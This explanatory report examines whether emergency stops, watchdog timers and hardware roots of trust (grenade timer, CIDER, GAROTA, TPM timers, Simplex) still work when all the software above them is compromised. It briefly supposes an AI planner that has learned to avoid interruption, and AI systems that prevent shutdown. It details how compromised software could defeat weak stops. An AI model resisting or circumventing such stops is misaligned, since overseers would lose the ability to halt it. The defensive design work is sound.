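# Can a Safety Stop Survive the Compromise of All the Software Above It?

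## What it means for a stop to survive compromised software

A safety stop consists of a mechanism that halts a machine or cuts its power, the signal that triggers it, and the path by which it acts. Examples include the red button beside a production line and a timer that resets a frozen processor. Several researchers have also proposed circuits inside AI chips that would halt computation once a licence expires. The European Union's machinery regulation (2026) requires manufacturers to fit most machines with an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode, as a backup to other safeguards rather than a substitute for them.

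Engineers have traditionally designed stops to handle accidents such as a broken wire, a worn contact or an operator's mistake. It is much less clear that a stop will still work against an attacker who has taken over the machine's software, because the attacker can falsify readings, discard messages and try again after each failure.

For example, the motors of a factory robot arm might draw their current through a relay, an electrically operated switch. When the relay opens, the motors lose power and spring-loaded brakes hold the joints. An AI planner chooses the arm's movements, an operating system runs the planner and handles the network, and a motor controller turns each movement into currents. These all sit above the relay and are part of the upper software, which is everything between the source of commands and the stop, including ordinary firmware (the software stored in a device's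 own chips). The upper software is compromised when it follows an attacker or a misbehaving program instead of its operator. Which of the two it follows makes little difference to the stop, because a planner that has learned to avoid interruption and a criminal with a stolen password can do much the same things once they control the operating system.

### The links of a stop

Pressing the button does not by itself halt the arm. Four things have to work in turn:

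1. The signal: a pressed button, a network message, a sensor reading past its limit, or the absence of a message that should have come.
2. The decision: some circuit or program turns the signal into an order to open the relay.
3. The path: the order travels to the relay, over its own wire or over a data bus that other parts also use.
4. The power cut: the relay opens, the current ceases and the arm comes to rest.

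If any link fails, the arm keeps moving. An attacker needs to defeat only one, so the stop is only as hard to defeat as the easiest of the four links. A good relay adds nothing if the order to open it comes from the operating system. If the designer wires the button to an ordinary input of the motor controller, the button works in every test because the controller passes the press along, but it stops working once the controller runs an attacker's code. A second relay in series with the first would not help, since it strengthens only the power cut.

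*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, recommends that stopping functions keep working even if the main application controller is compromised. For industrial robots, it adds that an emergency stop should not rely solely on ordinary application commands, and that designers should protect the complete stopping chain, including its software and wireless interfaces. One reason, given in its discussion of motors and drives, is that an attacker who controls the low-level motor controller can override the planner's commands and defeat any collision limits the planner imposed. A limit inside the planner is therefore not a stop in the sense meant here. These are design recommendations, not findings about robots already in factories.

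Opening the relay to cut power helps only if the unpowered arm is in a safe state, meaning that it does no harm if left alone. An arm with good brakes meets this condition, but a raised arm without them drops its load. Feng and colleagues warn that sudden braking at high speed can also cause a dangerous drop. The European Union's regulation requires that no moving part, and no piece the machine is holding, falls or flies off when the power or the network connection fails.

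### The claim, stated exactly

"The stop survives compromise" is too loose to argue about. A version that can be right or wrong goes like this: for every behaviour of the upper software, a trigger leads to the safe state within time T, provided that assumptions A hold. In symbols, with u for a behaviour of the upper software and t for a moment in time:

∀u ∀t: A ∧ trigger(t) → safe(t + T)

Here safe(t + T) means that the machine has reached the safe state by time t + T and stays in it until an authorised person restarts it.

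The claim is hard to establish mostly because it must hold "for every behaviour" of the upper software. Tests cover a finite number of behaviours, and an attacker looks for one that nobody tested. An engineer therefore has to show that the upper software has no influence over any link, or prove that its influence can do no harm. The phrase also limits what A can include. If A included the assumption that the operating system forwards stop messages, the claim would be easy to satisfy but worthless, because that assumption excludes the behaviours at issue.

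T has to suit the machine. FME (2024), a Dutch trade association for the technology industry, tells makers of wireless machine controls to begin an automatic stop after at most half a second without a connection. An arm whose tip moves at two metres a second still covers a metre in that time. In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, Xu, Huber and colleagues describe CIDER, a system that lets the owner of many small networked devices force any of them to run software of the owner's choice "within a bounded amount of time". They suggest that the bound might be an hour for a network of traffic lights.

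Some guarantees contain no T. Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik (2021), in *GAROTA*, designed a hardware monitor for very small processors and proved a property that they call the guaranteed trigger. In simplified form it reads

G(trigger → F(trusted code starts))

where G means "at every moment" and F means "at some later moment". The property holds even if an attacker controls all the software outside the trusted code, which is a strong result. But the formula puts no limit on how much later the later moment may be, and it ends when the trusted code starts, with the relay still closed. Getting from there to a motionless arm takes a time bound, trusted code without errors and a working path to the relay.

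All of that goes into A, and people disagree about A. Part of it is a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to be able and unable to do. Aliaj and colleagues assume the attacker controls all of the device's software outside the trusted code, but they exclude physical attacks and attacks that jam or flood the network. Xu and colleagues also consider only remote attackers. They allow interference with the network but assume that nobody can block it indefinitely, citing the security company Symantec's observation that in one quarter of 2015 fewer than one per cent of network-flooding attacks lasted more than 24 hours. That figure describes ordinary attacks, and an attacker with one particular target might well persist for longer.

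The rest of A concerns the defender's own equipment. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. If an arm's stop button directly interrupts the relay's supply, the base is little more than the button, a wire, the relay and the brakes. If the button is wired to the motor controller instead, the base also includes the controller's firmware and anything that can rewrite it. CIDER's base includes the owner's server, which Xu and colleagues assume is secure.

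The trusted computing base usually includes a root of trust, a small component, most often hardware, that the designer assumes behaves correctly and that other checks rely on. Most roots of trust are passive. They can report on a device, for instance by attestation (signed evidence of which software it has loaded), but they cannot make it act. Reporting is not enough because, as Aliaj and colleagues explain, malware in control of the device can discard a request before the root of trust receives it. An active root of trust can force an action. *ACFA* (2023), a later design that builds on their work, describes the aim as availability under software compromise, with a link between trigger and action that holds whatever the rest of the software does. Our arm needs such a link between the button and the relay, which could be just a wire.

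### Stopping on command and stopping by default

An arm can halt because a message arrives or because one fails to arrive. A stop on command works only if a message or signal reaches it. If the message comes over the network and a compromised operating system receives it, the attacker can discard it. Radio jamming or a cut cable can also block the message, even when no software is compromised.

A default-off stop acts unless someone renews the permission to continue in time. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) has long required a simple version of this: a machine under wireless control must stop automatically when it does not receive correct control signals, including when communication is lost. An attacker who wants the arm to keep moving can't do so by blocking messages, because the arm stops when renewals don't arrive. That attacker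 needs a false renewal instead, so the stop depends on integrity, meaning that only the operator can produce a valid renewal.

The common watchdog timer fails on this point. It is a counter that resets a processor unless software reloads it in time, and it is a good remedy for a program that has frozen. But the software it watches can also reload it, and as Xu and colleagues note, compromised firmware can therefore put off the reset forever. They replace it with an authenticated watchdog timer, which only a signed message from a remote authority can postpone. The exchange runs as follows:

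1. The timer produces a nonce, a number used once.
2. The device's own software, which nobody needs to trust, carries the nonce to the owner's server together with signed evidence of which firmware the device is running.
3. If the owner's policy permits that firmware, the server returns a ticket containing the nonce, a number of seconds and a digital signature.
4. The timer checks the nonce and the signature, and adds the seconds to the time remaining.

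Compromised software can deliver the ticket or lose it. It cannot write one, and the nonce prevents it from using an old one again.

Designs for AI chips use the same principle. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences that each let a chip perform a limited amount of computation before its users must request another, and lists forged licences as a key risk. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the usual defence against forgery, in which the provider signs each licence with a private key and the chip uses a public key, stored in memory that nobody can modify, to check the signature.

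Default-off stops add a delay. After the operator decides to refuse further renewals, the arm keeps running until its current permission expires, at most L seconds later. The relay and brakes then need another d seconds, so the longest time to stop is T = L + d. Xu and colleagues mention a day as a possible first setting for their timer. For the arm, L would have to be a fraction of a second, which would require several renewals every second over a network that never delays them.

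They also cause false alarms. A network outage or a crashed server halts the arm just as a refusal does, and a saboteur can interrupt production simply by blocking the renewals. Such halts may be tolerable in a factory but are less so in a lift. For devices like lifts, Xu and colleagues suggest a safe mode, in which a protected copy of simpler software keeps the lift running with its network connection off. *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities that drew on comments from more than 100 conference participants, raises a related difficulty with driving, which some other system has to take over after a shutdown. FME's guidance permits a controlled stop instead of an emergency stop when the connection drops.

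A designer can combine the two by using a relay that stays closed only while current flows through a loop of wire, with a button that interrupts the loop. Pressing the button or cutting the wire opens the relay. Software cannot forge permission, because that would require bridging the loop with another piece of wire. A worker in a hurry can still do this by hand.

### Three requirements from 1972

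Much of this reasoning goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but any user who could write programs might subvert the operating system that kept them apart. Anderson's panel recommended first defining the threats and then building the system around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

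For the arm, "always invoked" means that all motor current passes through the relay. A maintenance bypass or a separate power supply for one joint breaks this requirement. Anderson explains that if the check does not cover some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to verify.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) applies "tamperproof" to alteration both by program and by hand. No physical object withstands every tool, so a more useful distinction is between tamper-resistant hardware, which is hard to alter at a stated cost, and tamper-evident hardware, which shows traces of alteration. A seal on the relay cabinet is tamper-evident. It lets an inspector see that somebody opened the cabinet, but it does not protect anyone who stands beside the arm between the tampering and the inspection.

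The size of a safety mechanism matters because people can't verify code that is too long to read through. Anderson's example was the Honeywell HIS 635, a computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. Even if the operating system is counted as part of the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Halting a machine takes much less code than repairing it. The timer that Xu and colleagues built on a separate board needed 200 lines of code plus a cryptographic library of 3,600 lines, while CIDER's code on a device comes to about 23,000 lines in total because it also has to fetch and install new software.

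The reference monitor is not quite a stop, because its job is to refuse, while a stop has to make something happen. A monitor that refused everything by mistake would still keep the Air Force's secrets. The default-off stop comes closest to a reference monitor, because it withholds motor power from the upper software unless there is a valid permission. Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes reliable identification of users, physical protection, secure communications and hardware that works. The panel thought that faulty hardware had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. Several of these assumptions are now the contested part of A.

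### Four views

One view is that small hardware, separate from the upper software, can guarantee the stop. Aliaj and colleagues and Xu and colleagues have proposed designs that try to do this. A second group wants the stop inside AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of independent security blocks per chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Sceptics about hardware hold that its assurance is always conditional, partly because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a root of trust does not by itself show that a chip is free of malicious modifications. Others expect different parts of the system to fail before the stop does. Possible examples in the *Singapore Consensus* include systems spread over many machines and AI systems that actively prevent people from shutting them down.

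All four could accept the formula with its T and A. They differ on whether the upper software can reach the stop through shared components, and on whether the hardware withstands people with physical access, dishonest suppliers and broken cryptography.

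## The view that a small hardware circuit can guarantee the stop

Software cannot rewire a chip, so an attacker who controls every program on a processor can still do only what the circuits allow. If no instruction can hold back a particular signal, no program can either. Researchers in embedded security, who work on the small computers inside meters, lifts and cars, base their case for a guaranteed stop on this limit. They add that a circuit with a few dozen parts can be checked completely, while an operating system cannot. The argument develops across three designs from 2000, 2019 and 2021.

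### A counter that nobody can reload

Stajano and Anderson (2000), in *The Grenade Timer*, give the example of a prepaid electricity meter, which cuts the power when the customer's credit runs out. (This is Ross Anderson, not the author of the 1972 Air Force study.) Suppose the meter also runs a program from the customer's bank that tops up the credit. If the bank's program gets stuck in an endless loop, or if somebody wrote it to monopolize the processor, the meter's own software never runs again and so never cuts the power, even though the switch still works.

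Larger processors have a protected mode, in which the hardware reserves some operations for the operating system so that it can interrupt a program whose time is up. In 2000 most microcontrollers (cheap single-chip computers) had no such mode. Some had a watchdog timer, which resets the processor unless the software keeps reloading a counter. Engineers had developed it for industrial plants where electrical noise could flip bits in memory and leave a machine executing nonsense. A machine in that state stops reloading the counter and is reset, but a malicious program can keep reloading it to avoid the reset.

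For example, the operating system might load the counter with 20 million clock cycles before it hands the processor to the bank's program. But without a protected mode, every program can do whatever the operating system can, so the bank's program can keep reloading the counter.

Stajano and Anderson removed that operation from the hardware. Their counter accepts a new value only while it stands still. Once it is running, nothing can reload or stop it, not even the operating system that started it, just as nobody can put the pin back into a thrown grenade. The signals of the timer follow the metaphor:

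- LOAD and COUNT_VALUE set the number of clock cycles. They work only while the counter stands still.
- PULL_PIN starts the countdown. It also works only while the counter stands still.
- IS_FIZZING is 1 during the countdown and 0 otherwise.
- BOOM goes to 1 for one clock cycle when the counter reaches zero. A wire carries it to the processor's reset input.
- FIRE works only during the countdown and causes the reset at once, so that a program which finishes early can hand the processor back.

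A malicious program can affect this timer only by ending its own turn sooner. Stajano and Anderson compare the change with the step from a checksum to a cryptographic hash. Both detect random errors in a message, but only the hash detects deliberate changes, because a forger can adjust the message until its checksum matches.

The reset protects the machine only if the bank's program cannot tamper with the operating system's memory. After a reset, the processor jumps to a fixed address and runs whatever code is there. The counter is stopped at that point, so this code can set it. If the bank's program has overwritten the code, the reset gives the attacker the whole machine. Read-only memory protects the code, but the operating system's working data stay exposed, and a device that accepts updates may keep its operating system in rewritable memory. Stajano and Anderson therefore extended the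 timer to the address lines between processor and memory. During the countdown, it replaces the top bits of every address with a value that the operating system chose beforehand, which confines the bank's program to one block of memory. They were less satisfied with their methods for passing control between the program and the operating system, and asked readers for better ones.

The grenade timer sets a definite time limit. On a 16 MHz processor, a countdown of 20 million cycles ends after 1.25 seconds, whatever the program does. The paper argues for this from the simplicity of the design and contains neither a formal proof nor measurements of a working timer. A practical drawback is that every countdown ends in a reset. This is acceptable for a meter that runs a guest program briefly, but impractical for a robot arm or a traffic light, which would restart at fixed intervals all day.

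### CIDER and the choice of what runs next

CIDER, the recovery system for networked devices, keeps the forced reset but makes it rare. It gives the owner what Xu and colleagues call dominance, the power to make a device run any code the owner chooses within a bounded time. That code can be simple. For traffic lights, they suggest a temporary program that flashes red, and for the robot arm it could be a few lines that keep the relay open.

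CIDER obtains dominance from two mechanisms. A reset trigger takes the processor away from whatever is running, and a gated boot ensures that only software the owner currently permits can start afterwards. Both depend on never running trusted and untrusted code side by side. CIDER's code runs alone immediately after a reset, then protects itself and hands over the processor. This avoids relying on the hardware that most processors have for separating programs while they run, which is complicated and has a long record of flaws.

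It protects itself with latches, which are circuits with two states, open and locked. Software can lock a latch at any moment, but only a reset opens it again. A write latch blocks changes to a region of storage, and a read-write latch blocks reading as well. As with the running grenade timer, even software with every privilege cannot undo a locked latch, because the hardware gives it no operation to do so.

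In its simplest form, the gated boot goes like this:

1. A reset returns the processor, and any other component that can write to memory, to a known starting state. It also opens the latches.
2. CIDER reads the device's secret, derives the keys for signing its messages with a standard device-identity scheme, and locks a read-write latch over the secret.
3. It computes a hash of the firmware in storage and sends it to the owner's server, signed and with a nonce.
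4. If the server approves the firmware, it returns a signed permission with the same nonce. If not, it names an update, which CIDER downloads and installs in place of the old firmware.
5. CIDER locks a write latch over its own code and data, starts the timer, and hands the processor to the firmware.

A timer that nobody can postpone would already make this design secure, but it would keep resetting healthy devices. The authenticated watchdog timer avoids this by accepting signed tickets that add time. Starting the timer is a latched operation, so compromised firmware cannot restart it with a longer period or with the attacker's own key.

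Xu and colleagues also wanted to spare healthy devices the wait for the server at every boot. The running firmware can fetch a boot ticket in advance, which contains a nonce that CIDER generated at the previous boot, and the next boot then needs no network. This convenience has a price for anyone who wants to use CIDER as a stop. Firmware that fetched its boot ticket before the owner noticed the compromise will start once more after the reset, flaw included, and the timer will begin a new initial period. If L is the time left on the timer when the owner refuses further tickets, and T₀ is the initial period, an attacker who breaks in again can hold the device for about

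L + T₀

The four hours left plus an initial period of one day make 28 hours. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the extra boot and recommend a shorter timeout to compensate.

A simpler remedy may exist for the robot arm. The timer signals expiry on a single pin, which Xu and colleagues connect to the main board's reset input. A builder could connect the same pin to a relay that opens at that signal and stays open until a person closes it. The arm would then lose power after L, whatever software boots next.

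The code that CIDER has to trust is a difficulty for this view. CIDER's own logic accounts for only about 3,100 of the roughly 23,000 trusted lines. The rest consists of 4,700 lines that initialise the processor and board, 4,500 for other device drivers, 6,800 for networking and 3,600 for cryptography. Most of it is ordinary code that nobody has verified. Xu and colleagues reply that an attacker can exploit a bug only by influencing the conditions in which the code runs. The drivers run right after a reset, in nearly the same conditions every time, and CIDER acts on a ticket or an update only after a formally verified cryptographic library has checked its signature. Testing is therefore more useful here than it usually is against attackers, because an attacker can't easily create an unusual case that the tester missed.

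The networking code is the exception because it has to read whatever data arrives. CIDER therefore treats it as untrusted and runs it as a separate program, with all latches locked and the timer set to expire within seconds or minutes. An attacker who breaks into it gains no more power than one who controls the firmware, but could break in again after every reset until the network operator blocks the attack. This would delay the device's repair but not prevent the resets.

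This argument is good but falls short of a proof, because "nearly the same conditions" allows for some differences, and Xu and colleagues assume that a critical subset of CIDER's code has no vulnerabilities.

They built CIDER on three boards: the HummingBoard Edge, at about $240; the Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3, at $35 plus $120 for its carrier board; and the Nucleo-L476RG, at about $15. The timer ran on a small separate board whose microcontroller costs less than $3 in volume, and they estimate that cheaper parts could bring the hardware below $1. The boot times, in seconds, were as follows.

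| State of the device at boot | HummingBoard Edge | Raspberry Pi | Nucleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CIDER | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| CIDER, boot ticket present | 1.25 | 1.73 | 4.35 |
| CIDER, no boot ticket | 6.42 | 8.61 | 17.50 |
| CIDER, small update to install | 15.60 | 20.80 | 30.20 |

The delay was barely noticeable on the larger boards, but the smallest one needed more than four seconds for the cryptography alone. Once the devices were running, benchmark programs took only 0.28 to 0.64 per cent longer, even with a timer period of one minute, which Xu and colleagues regard as unreasonably short.

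Fetching a ticket from a cloud server took 635 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 566. This is longer than the half second that FME allows for wireless machine controls, so the arm would halt during a typical exchange. A server on the factory floor would respond faster, but the version of CIDER that Xu and colleagues tested suits devices that can stay compromised for minutes or hours without disaster.

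The latch also depends on how each board wires the storage chip's reset. On the HummingBoard, software could reset the storage chip without resetting the processor, which would have opened the write latch, so Xu and colleagues had to secure the latch with a secret number. The Raspberry Pi had the opposite problem. Its storage chip received no reset signal, so the latch stayed locked until they soldered a wire to the reset pin. An engineer who relied on the chip's data sheet alone would have missed both problems.

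### GAROTA and the proof that trusted code will run

CIDER came without a formal proof, and its timer needs a second microcontroller that costs more than the smallest processors. Aliaj and colleagues designed GAROTA for those processors, which handle 8 or 16 bits at a time, run at 1 to 16 MHz and can address about 64 kilobytes of memory. GAROTA is a circuit beside the processor. It monitors a few of the processor's signals, and its only output resets the device.

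It also allows more kinds of trigger, since any event that causes an interrupt will do. An interrupt is a hardware signal that makes the processor leave its current task and jump to a particular piece of code. Aliaj and colleagues built examples triggered by a sensor, a timer and a network message. Ordinary interrupts give no guarantee, because malware can switch them off, change the table of addresses the processor jumps to, or overwrite the code stored there.

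The first of GAROTA's two goals is the guaranteed trigger. PC stands for the program counter, which holds the address of the instruction now running, TCB for the memory region that holds the trusted code, and TCBmin and TCBmax for the addresses of its first and last instructions. The full version then reads

G(trigger → F(PC = TCBmin))

The second goal, re-trigger on failure, concerns what happens once the trusted code has started:

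G(PC ∈ TCB → [(¬irq ∧ ¬dma ∧ PC ∈ TCB) W (PC = TCBmax ∨ F(PC = TCBmin))])

Here irq means that an interrupt is occurring, and dma means that another component is accessing memory without going through the processor. W means "weak until". The condition before it holds until the condition after it becomes true, or forever if that never happens. So once the trusted code has started, it either runs undisturbed to its last instruction or will start again from the beginning. Aliaj and colleagues chose the weak form because some trusted code should never finish, such as a routine that opens the relay and then loops forever.

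The circuit enforces six rules, and its response to every violation is an immediate reset:

1. Only the trusted code may write to program memory, which holds the start-up code, the interrupt table and the trusted code itself.
2. Only the trusted code may change the settings of the trigger, such as the input pin or the timer period.
3. Only the trusted code may switch interrupts off.
4. The processor may leave the trusted code only from its last instruction.
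5. It may enter the trusted code only at its first instruction.
6. No interrupt and no direct memory access may occur while the trusted code runs.

The last rule, for example, is G(PC ∈ TCB ∧ (irq ∨ dma) → reset). A reset is useful because the start-up code runs the trusted code immediately, before any application. An attacker who breaks a rule therefore triggers the trusted code that the attack was meant to block.

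To check the design, Aliaj and colleagues wrote the rules as state machines with two to five states each. They then used a model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach, to confirm that the machines obey the rules. The check took 3.1 seconds on a desktop computer for 484 lines of hardware description. Model checking becomes impractical for large circuits because they can reach too many states, so a small circuit is easier to prove correct as well as cheaper to build.

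A second program then proved two theorems that connect the rules to the goals. Theorem 1 derives the guaranteed trigger from a formal model of the processor and the rules on program memory, trigger settings and switching off interrupts. In the model, a trigger always leads to the trusted code unless other software changes the trigger's configuration or switches interrupts off. Changing the configuration requires writing to program memory or to the trigger settings. Under the rules, either kind of write, or an attempt to switch interrupts off, causes a reset before it can take effect, so neither exception ever arises.

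Theorem 2 proves re-trigger on failure using the same model, the rule on program memory and the three rules about the trusted code. The processor resets if it leaves the trusted code early, enters it in the middle or is interrupted while running it. Since no other code can alter the start-up code, every reset leads back to the trusted code.

An attacker might try to cause one reset after another so that the trusted code keeps starting but never finishes. The formula for re-trigger on failure would permit this, because each new start satisfies it. Aliaj and colleagues rule it out with a separate, informal argument. After a reset, the start-up code runs first, followed by the trusted code. Interrupts and direct memory access stay off until software turns them on, so nothing can disturb this first run.

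GAROTA needs little extra hardware. On openMSP430, an open-source version of a popular small processor, it added 42 lookup tables (the basic units of logic in a programmable chip) to the existing 1,813, and 33 registers to the existing 692. It did not measurably slow the software, and it reserved two kilobytes of program memory by default. GAROTA can force an action, yet it needed less hardware than three passive roots of trust for the same processor, which can only report on one. This is partly because GAROTA uses the interrupt circuits that the processor already has.

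### What the theorems leave to the safety case

Aliaj and colleagues' main example is a temperature alarm that must sound even if malware controls the rest of the device. It works in four steps:

1. A heat-sensitive resistor sits in a circuit that raises an input pin to 5 volts when the temperature passes a threshold.
2. The change from low to high voltage causes an interrupt.
3. The interrupt starts the trusted code, which switches off other interrupts and turns on the pin that drives a buzzer.
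4. The trusted code counts to 100 million, turns the buzzer off, switches interrupts on again and returns the processor to the application.

The theorems show that malware cannot block the interrupt, rewrite the code or cut it short, but the alarm also depends on conditions they don't cover. The published listing turns the buzzer's pin on without first configuring it as an output, and none of the six rules protects that setting. Aliaj and colleagues probably left out the configuration line for brevity, but if the application configured the pin instead, compromised software could silence the buzzer even while the trusted code ran exactly as proved.

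For a real machine, an engineer would have to fill such gaps in a safety case, the documented argument that a machine is safe enough to use. Above all, it would need the deadline that the formula lacks. The design does contain the ingredients for one. Let i be the time from the trigger to the first trusted instruction, c the time the trusted code needs to order the relay open, r the time for a reset and start-up, and d the time for the relay and brakes to act. The worst case seems to be an attacker who disturbs the trusted code just before it gives the order. The device then resets and the trusted code starts again, this time undisturbed, so

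T = i + c + r + c + d

Aliaj and colleagues assume that the start-up code finishes but give no figure for r, so the builder has to measure or calculate it. It is probably short, since the Nucleo board in the CIDER tests, a more powerful device, booted in about a hundredth of a second without CIDER. Half a second for the whole sequence looks achievable if the trusted code opens the relay before doing anything else.

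The order matters because uninterruptible trusted code blocks everything else while it runs. At 16 MHz, counting to 100 million takes more than six seconds, even at one clock cycle per count. During that time, an operating system that relies on regular timer interrupts loses track of time. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) is about this problem.

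The safety case must also show that the arm stays stopped. GAROTA protects the trigger and the trusted code, but not the output pin once the trusted code has returned. Compromised software could then close the relay again. The trusted code can prevent this by never returning, which the weak until operator allows. Alternatively, the builder can use a relay that only a person can close.

Immediately after a reset, the trusted code may have no record of whether somebody pressed the button just before. In the published listing, the temperature alarm takes the safe option by sounding its buzzer at every start. The equivalent for the arm is to start with the relay open and close it only after checking the button.

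None of the three designs offers protection against a person with tools, and each takes other things for granted.

| | Grenade timer | CIDER | GAROTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the reset or the trusted code | Fixed number of clock cycles | Fixed number of seconds, which signed tickets extend | No limit in the proof |
| Evidence | Reasoning from the design | Prototypes on three boards | Machine-checked proof and one prototype |
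| Physical attack | Not considered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Hardware faults | Not considered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Errors in the trusted code | Not considered | Excluded for a critical subset | Excluded |
| Blocked network | Does not matter | Excluded if it lasts indefinitely | Excluded, but matters only for network triggers |

Some of these exclusions are less serious for a stop than for other uses. If an attacker blocks CIDER's network for a month, the owner cannot repair the device, but the timer still expires. Errors in the trusted code are a greater concern in CIDER than in GAROTA, whose alarm routine is about a dozen lines long. Aliaj and colleagues leave the routine's correctness to the developer, who can test or verify it before installation, which is reasonable for so short a routine. Neither system addresses physical attacks or faulty hardware.

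### Beyond the smallest processors

Most roots of trust in use are still passive. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) lists secure boot, key management and attestation among their functions in modern systems. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, which checks firmware at boot, signs reports about it and answers more than 100 kinds of command from the chip around it. Secure boot is active in one respect, since it prevents unapproved software from starting. But it acts only when the machine boots. It resembles CIDER's gated boot without the reset trigger, so it cannot stop compromised software that keeps running without a restart.

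An industry standard now includes the missing trigger. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip used in a wide range of computers and devices. Revision 1.59 of its specification, the industry body Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), added an Authenticated Countdown Timer. In *Defeating the Rise of Cyber Threats with Latest TPM 2.0 Specification* (Embedded Computing Design, 2020), Rob Spiger, one of CIDER's designers, explains that it works like CIDER's timer, with tickets from a cloud service. Spiger expected the timer to make the TPM an active component in future machines where the chip controls the power supply. The standard supplies the timer, but the manufacturer still has to connect it to something that stops the machine.

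In August 2022 the Trusted Computing Group also published requirements for latches and watchdogs as general building blocks. The group's *Ensuring cyber resilience from the hardware up* (2025) suggests using them in data centres, airport displays and car charging stations. A second version of the requirements, still in preparation in October 2026, is meant to cover recovery mechanisms that stay active after boot, which CIDER's code deliberately doesn't do. These documents describe what manufacturers could build, but don't show that many have built it.

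*TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) lets a remote verifier force a remedy on a device that uses a commercially available chip, the Arm Cortex-M33. This common microcontroller has a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the other software. Trusted code there records the path that an application takes through its instructions. When a protected timer expires, the trusted code takes over the processor, sends the record to the verifier and keeps control until the verifier answers. The verifier can let the application continue or order a remedy, such as shutting the device down. The design needs no new circuits, but unlike CIDER it relies on separating trusted and untrusted code while both are in use. The same is true of Lazarus, a successor to CIDER.

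All this waiting slows programs down. Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2026), in *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing*, measured the slowdown on four applications, including a syringe pump and the motor control of a small rover, with a simulated network delay of 100 milliseconds. Under ACFA, the earlier design that holds the processor until each answer arrives, the programs took 49 to 71 per cent longer than with a system that does not guarantee delivery. Their design, CARAMEL, lets the application continue while a separate circuit handles the communication. This reduced the increase to between 25 and 41 per cent, or between 16 and 23 per cent with twice the memory for records. The circuit adds 541 lookup tables and 283 registers, many times what GAROTA needs, and the design likewise excludes physical attacks.

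CARAMEL also behaves like a default-off stop when the verifier stops responding. Once the memory for records is full, the trusted code keeps control of the processor until an authenticated answer arrives, so blocking the network eventually freezes the application. But freezing the program that controls a syringe pump does not necessarily stop the pump, because if the motor's output was on, it stays on unless the trusted code turns it off.

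CARAMEL runs on openMSP430, the small processor that Aliaj and colleagues used five years earlier. Caulfield and colleagues limit TRACES to single-core processors without an operating system. For larger machines, the idea exists mostly as proposals. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) cites one for computers with isolated processor environments, in which a failed self-check makes the storage hardware restore an earlier version of the firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate processor, inside a tamper-protected enclosure, to enforce rules on AI chips. Nobody has yet produced a proof like GAROTA's for a chip of that size. Such a proof would have to model many cores, shared memory and several other components that can cause a reset or write to memory on their own.

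## The view that a machine's slowness gives the defender enough time

Cutting the power does not make every machine safe. A helicopter falls when its motors stop, and a reset a minute after an attacker takes over is too late to save it. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017), Abdi, Chen and colleagues used the physics of the machine to work out how soon the reset has to come.

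Abdi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls all the software is still limited by the strength of the machine's motors and heaters, so pushing the machine from a safe state to an unsafe one takes time, perhaps a second for a small helicopter and more than an hour for a heated warehouse. If clean software takes over before then, with enough time left to reverse what the attacker has done, the machine stays safe. They describe this as decoupling physical safety from software security, meaning that the designer can assume every attack on the software succeeds and still protect the machine.

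### A simple controller behind a complex one

The clean software includes a safety controller, which comes from an older design called Simplex. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that hasn't. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and it must finish by a deadline. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

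Checking a machine's commands is harder, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is right. Sha proposes checking where the command would lead. The system accepts the command if the simple controller could still stabilise the machine from there, and otherwise rejects it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

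Engineers developed Simplex to cope with errors, and one of Sha's conditions is that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part. This is hard to ensure when an attacker controls the operating system both parts run on. *The System-Level Simplex Architecture* (2009) puts the safety controller in separate hardware, and its test pendulum withstood deliberate faults in both the software controller and the operating system. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (Chen, Hasan and Mohan, 2017) describes several security designs in which a small trusted processor watches the timing or memory use of an untrusted one, though such monitors can miss an attack.

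Abdi and colleagues wanted a guarantee that did not depend on detecting the attack or on a second computer. Their safety controller runs on the same processor as the software it protects against, but never at the same time. The processor always restarts from read-only storage between running one and the other, much as in CIDER.

### Admissible, recoverable and reachable states

The method describes the machine by its state x, a list of numbers such as the temperatures of a room and its floor, or the angles and speeds of a helicopter. It uses three kinds of set:

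- The admissible states, S, violate none of the safety limits. In the warehouse example, the room has to stay between 20°C and 30°C.
- The recoverable states, R, are the admissible states from which the safety controller can keep the machine admissible from then on.
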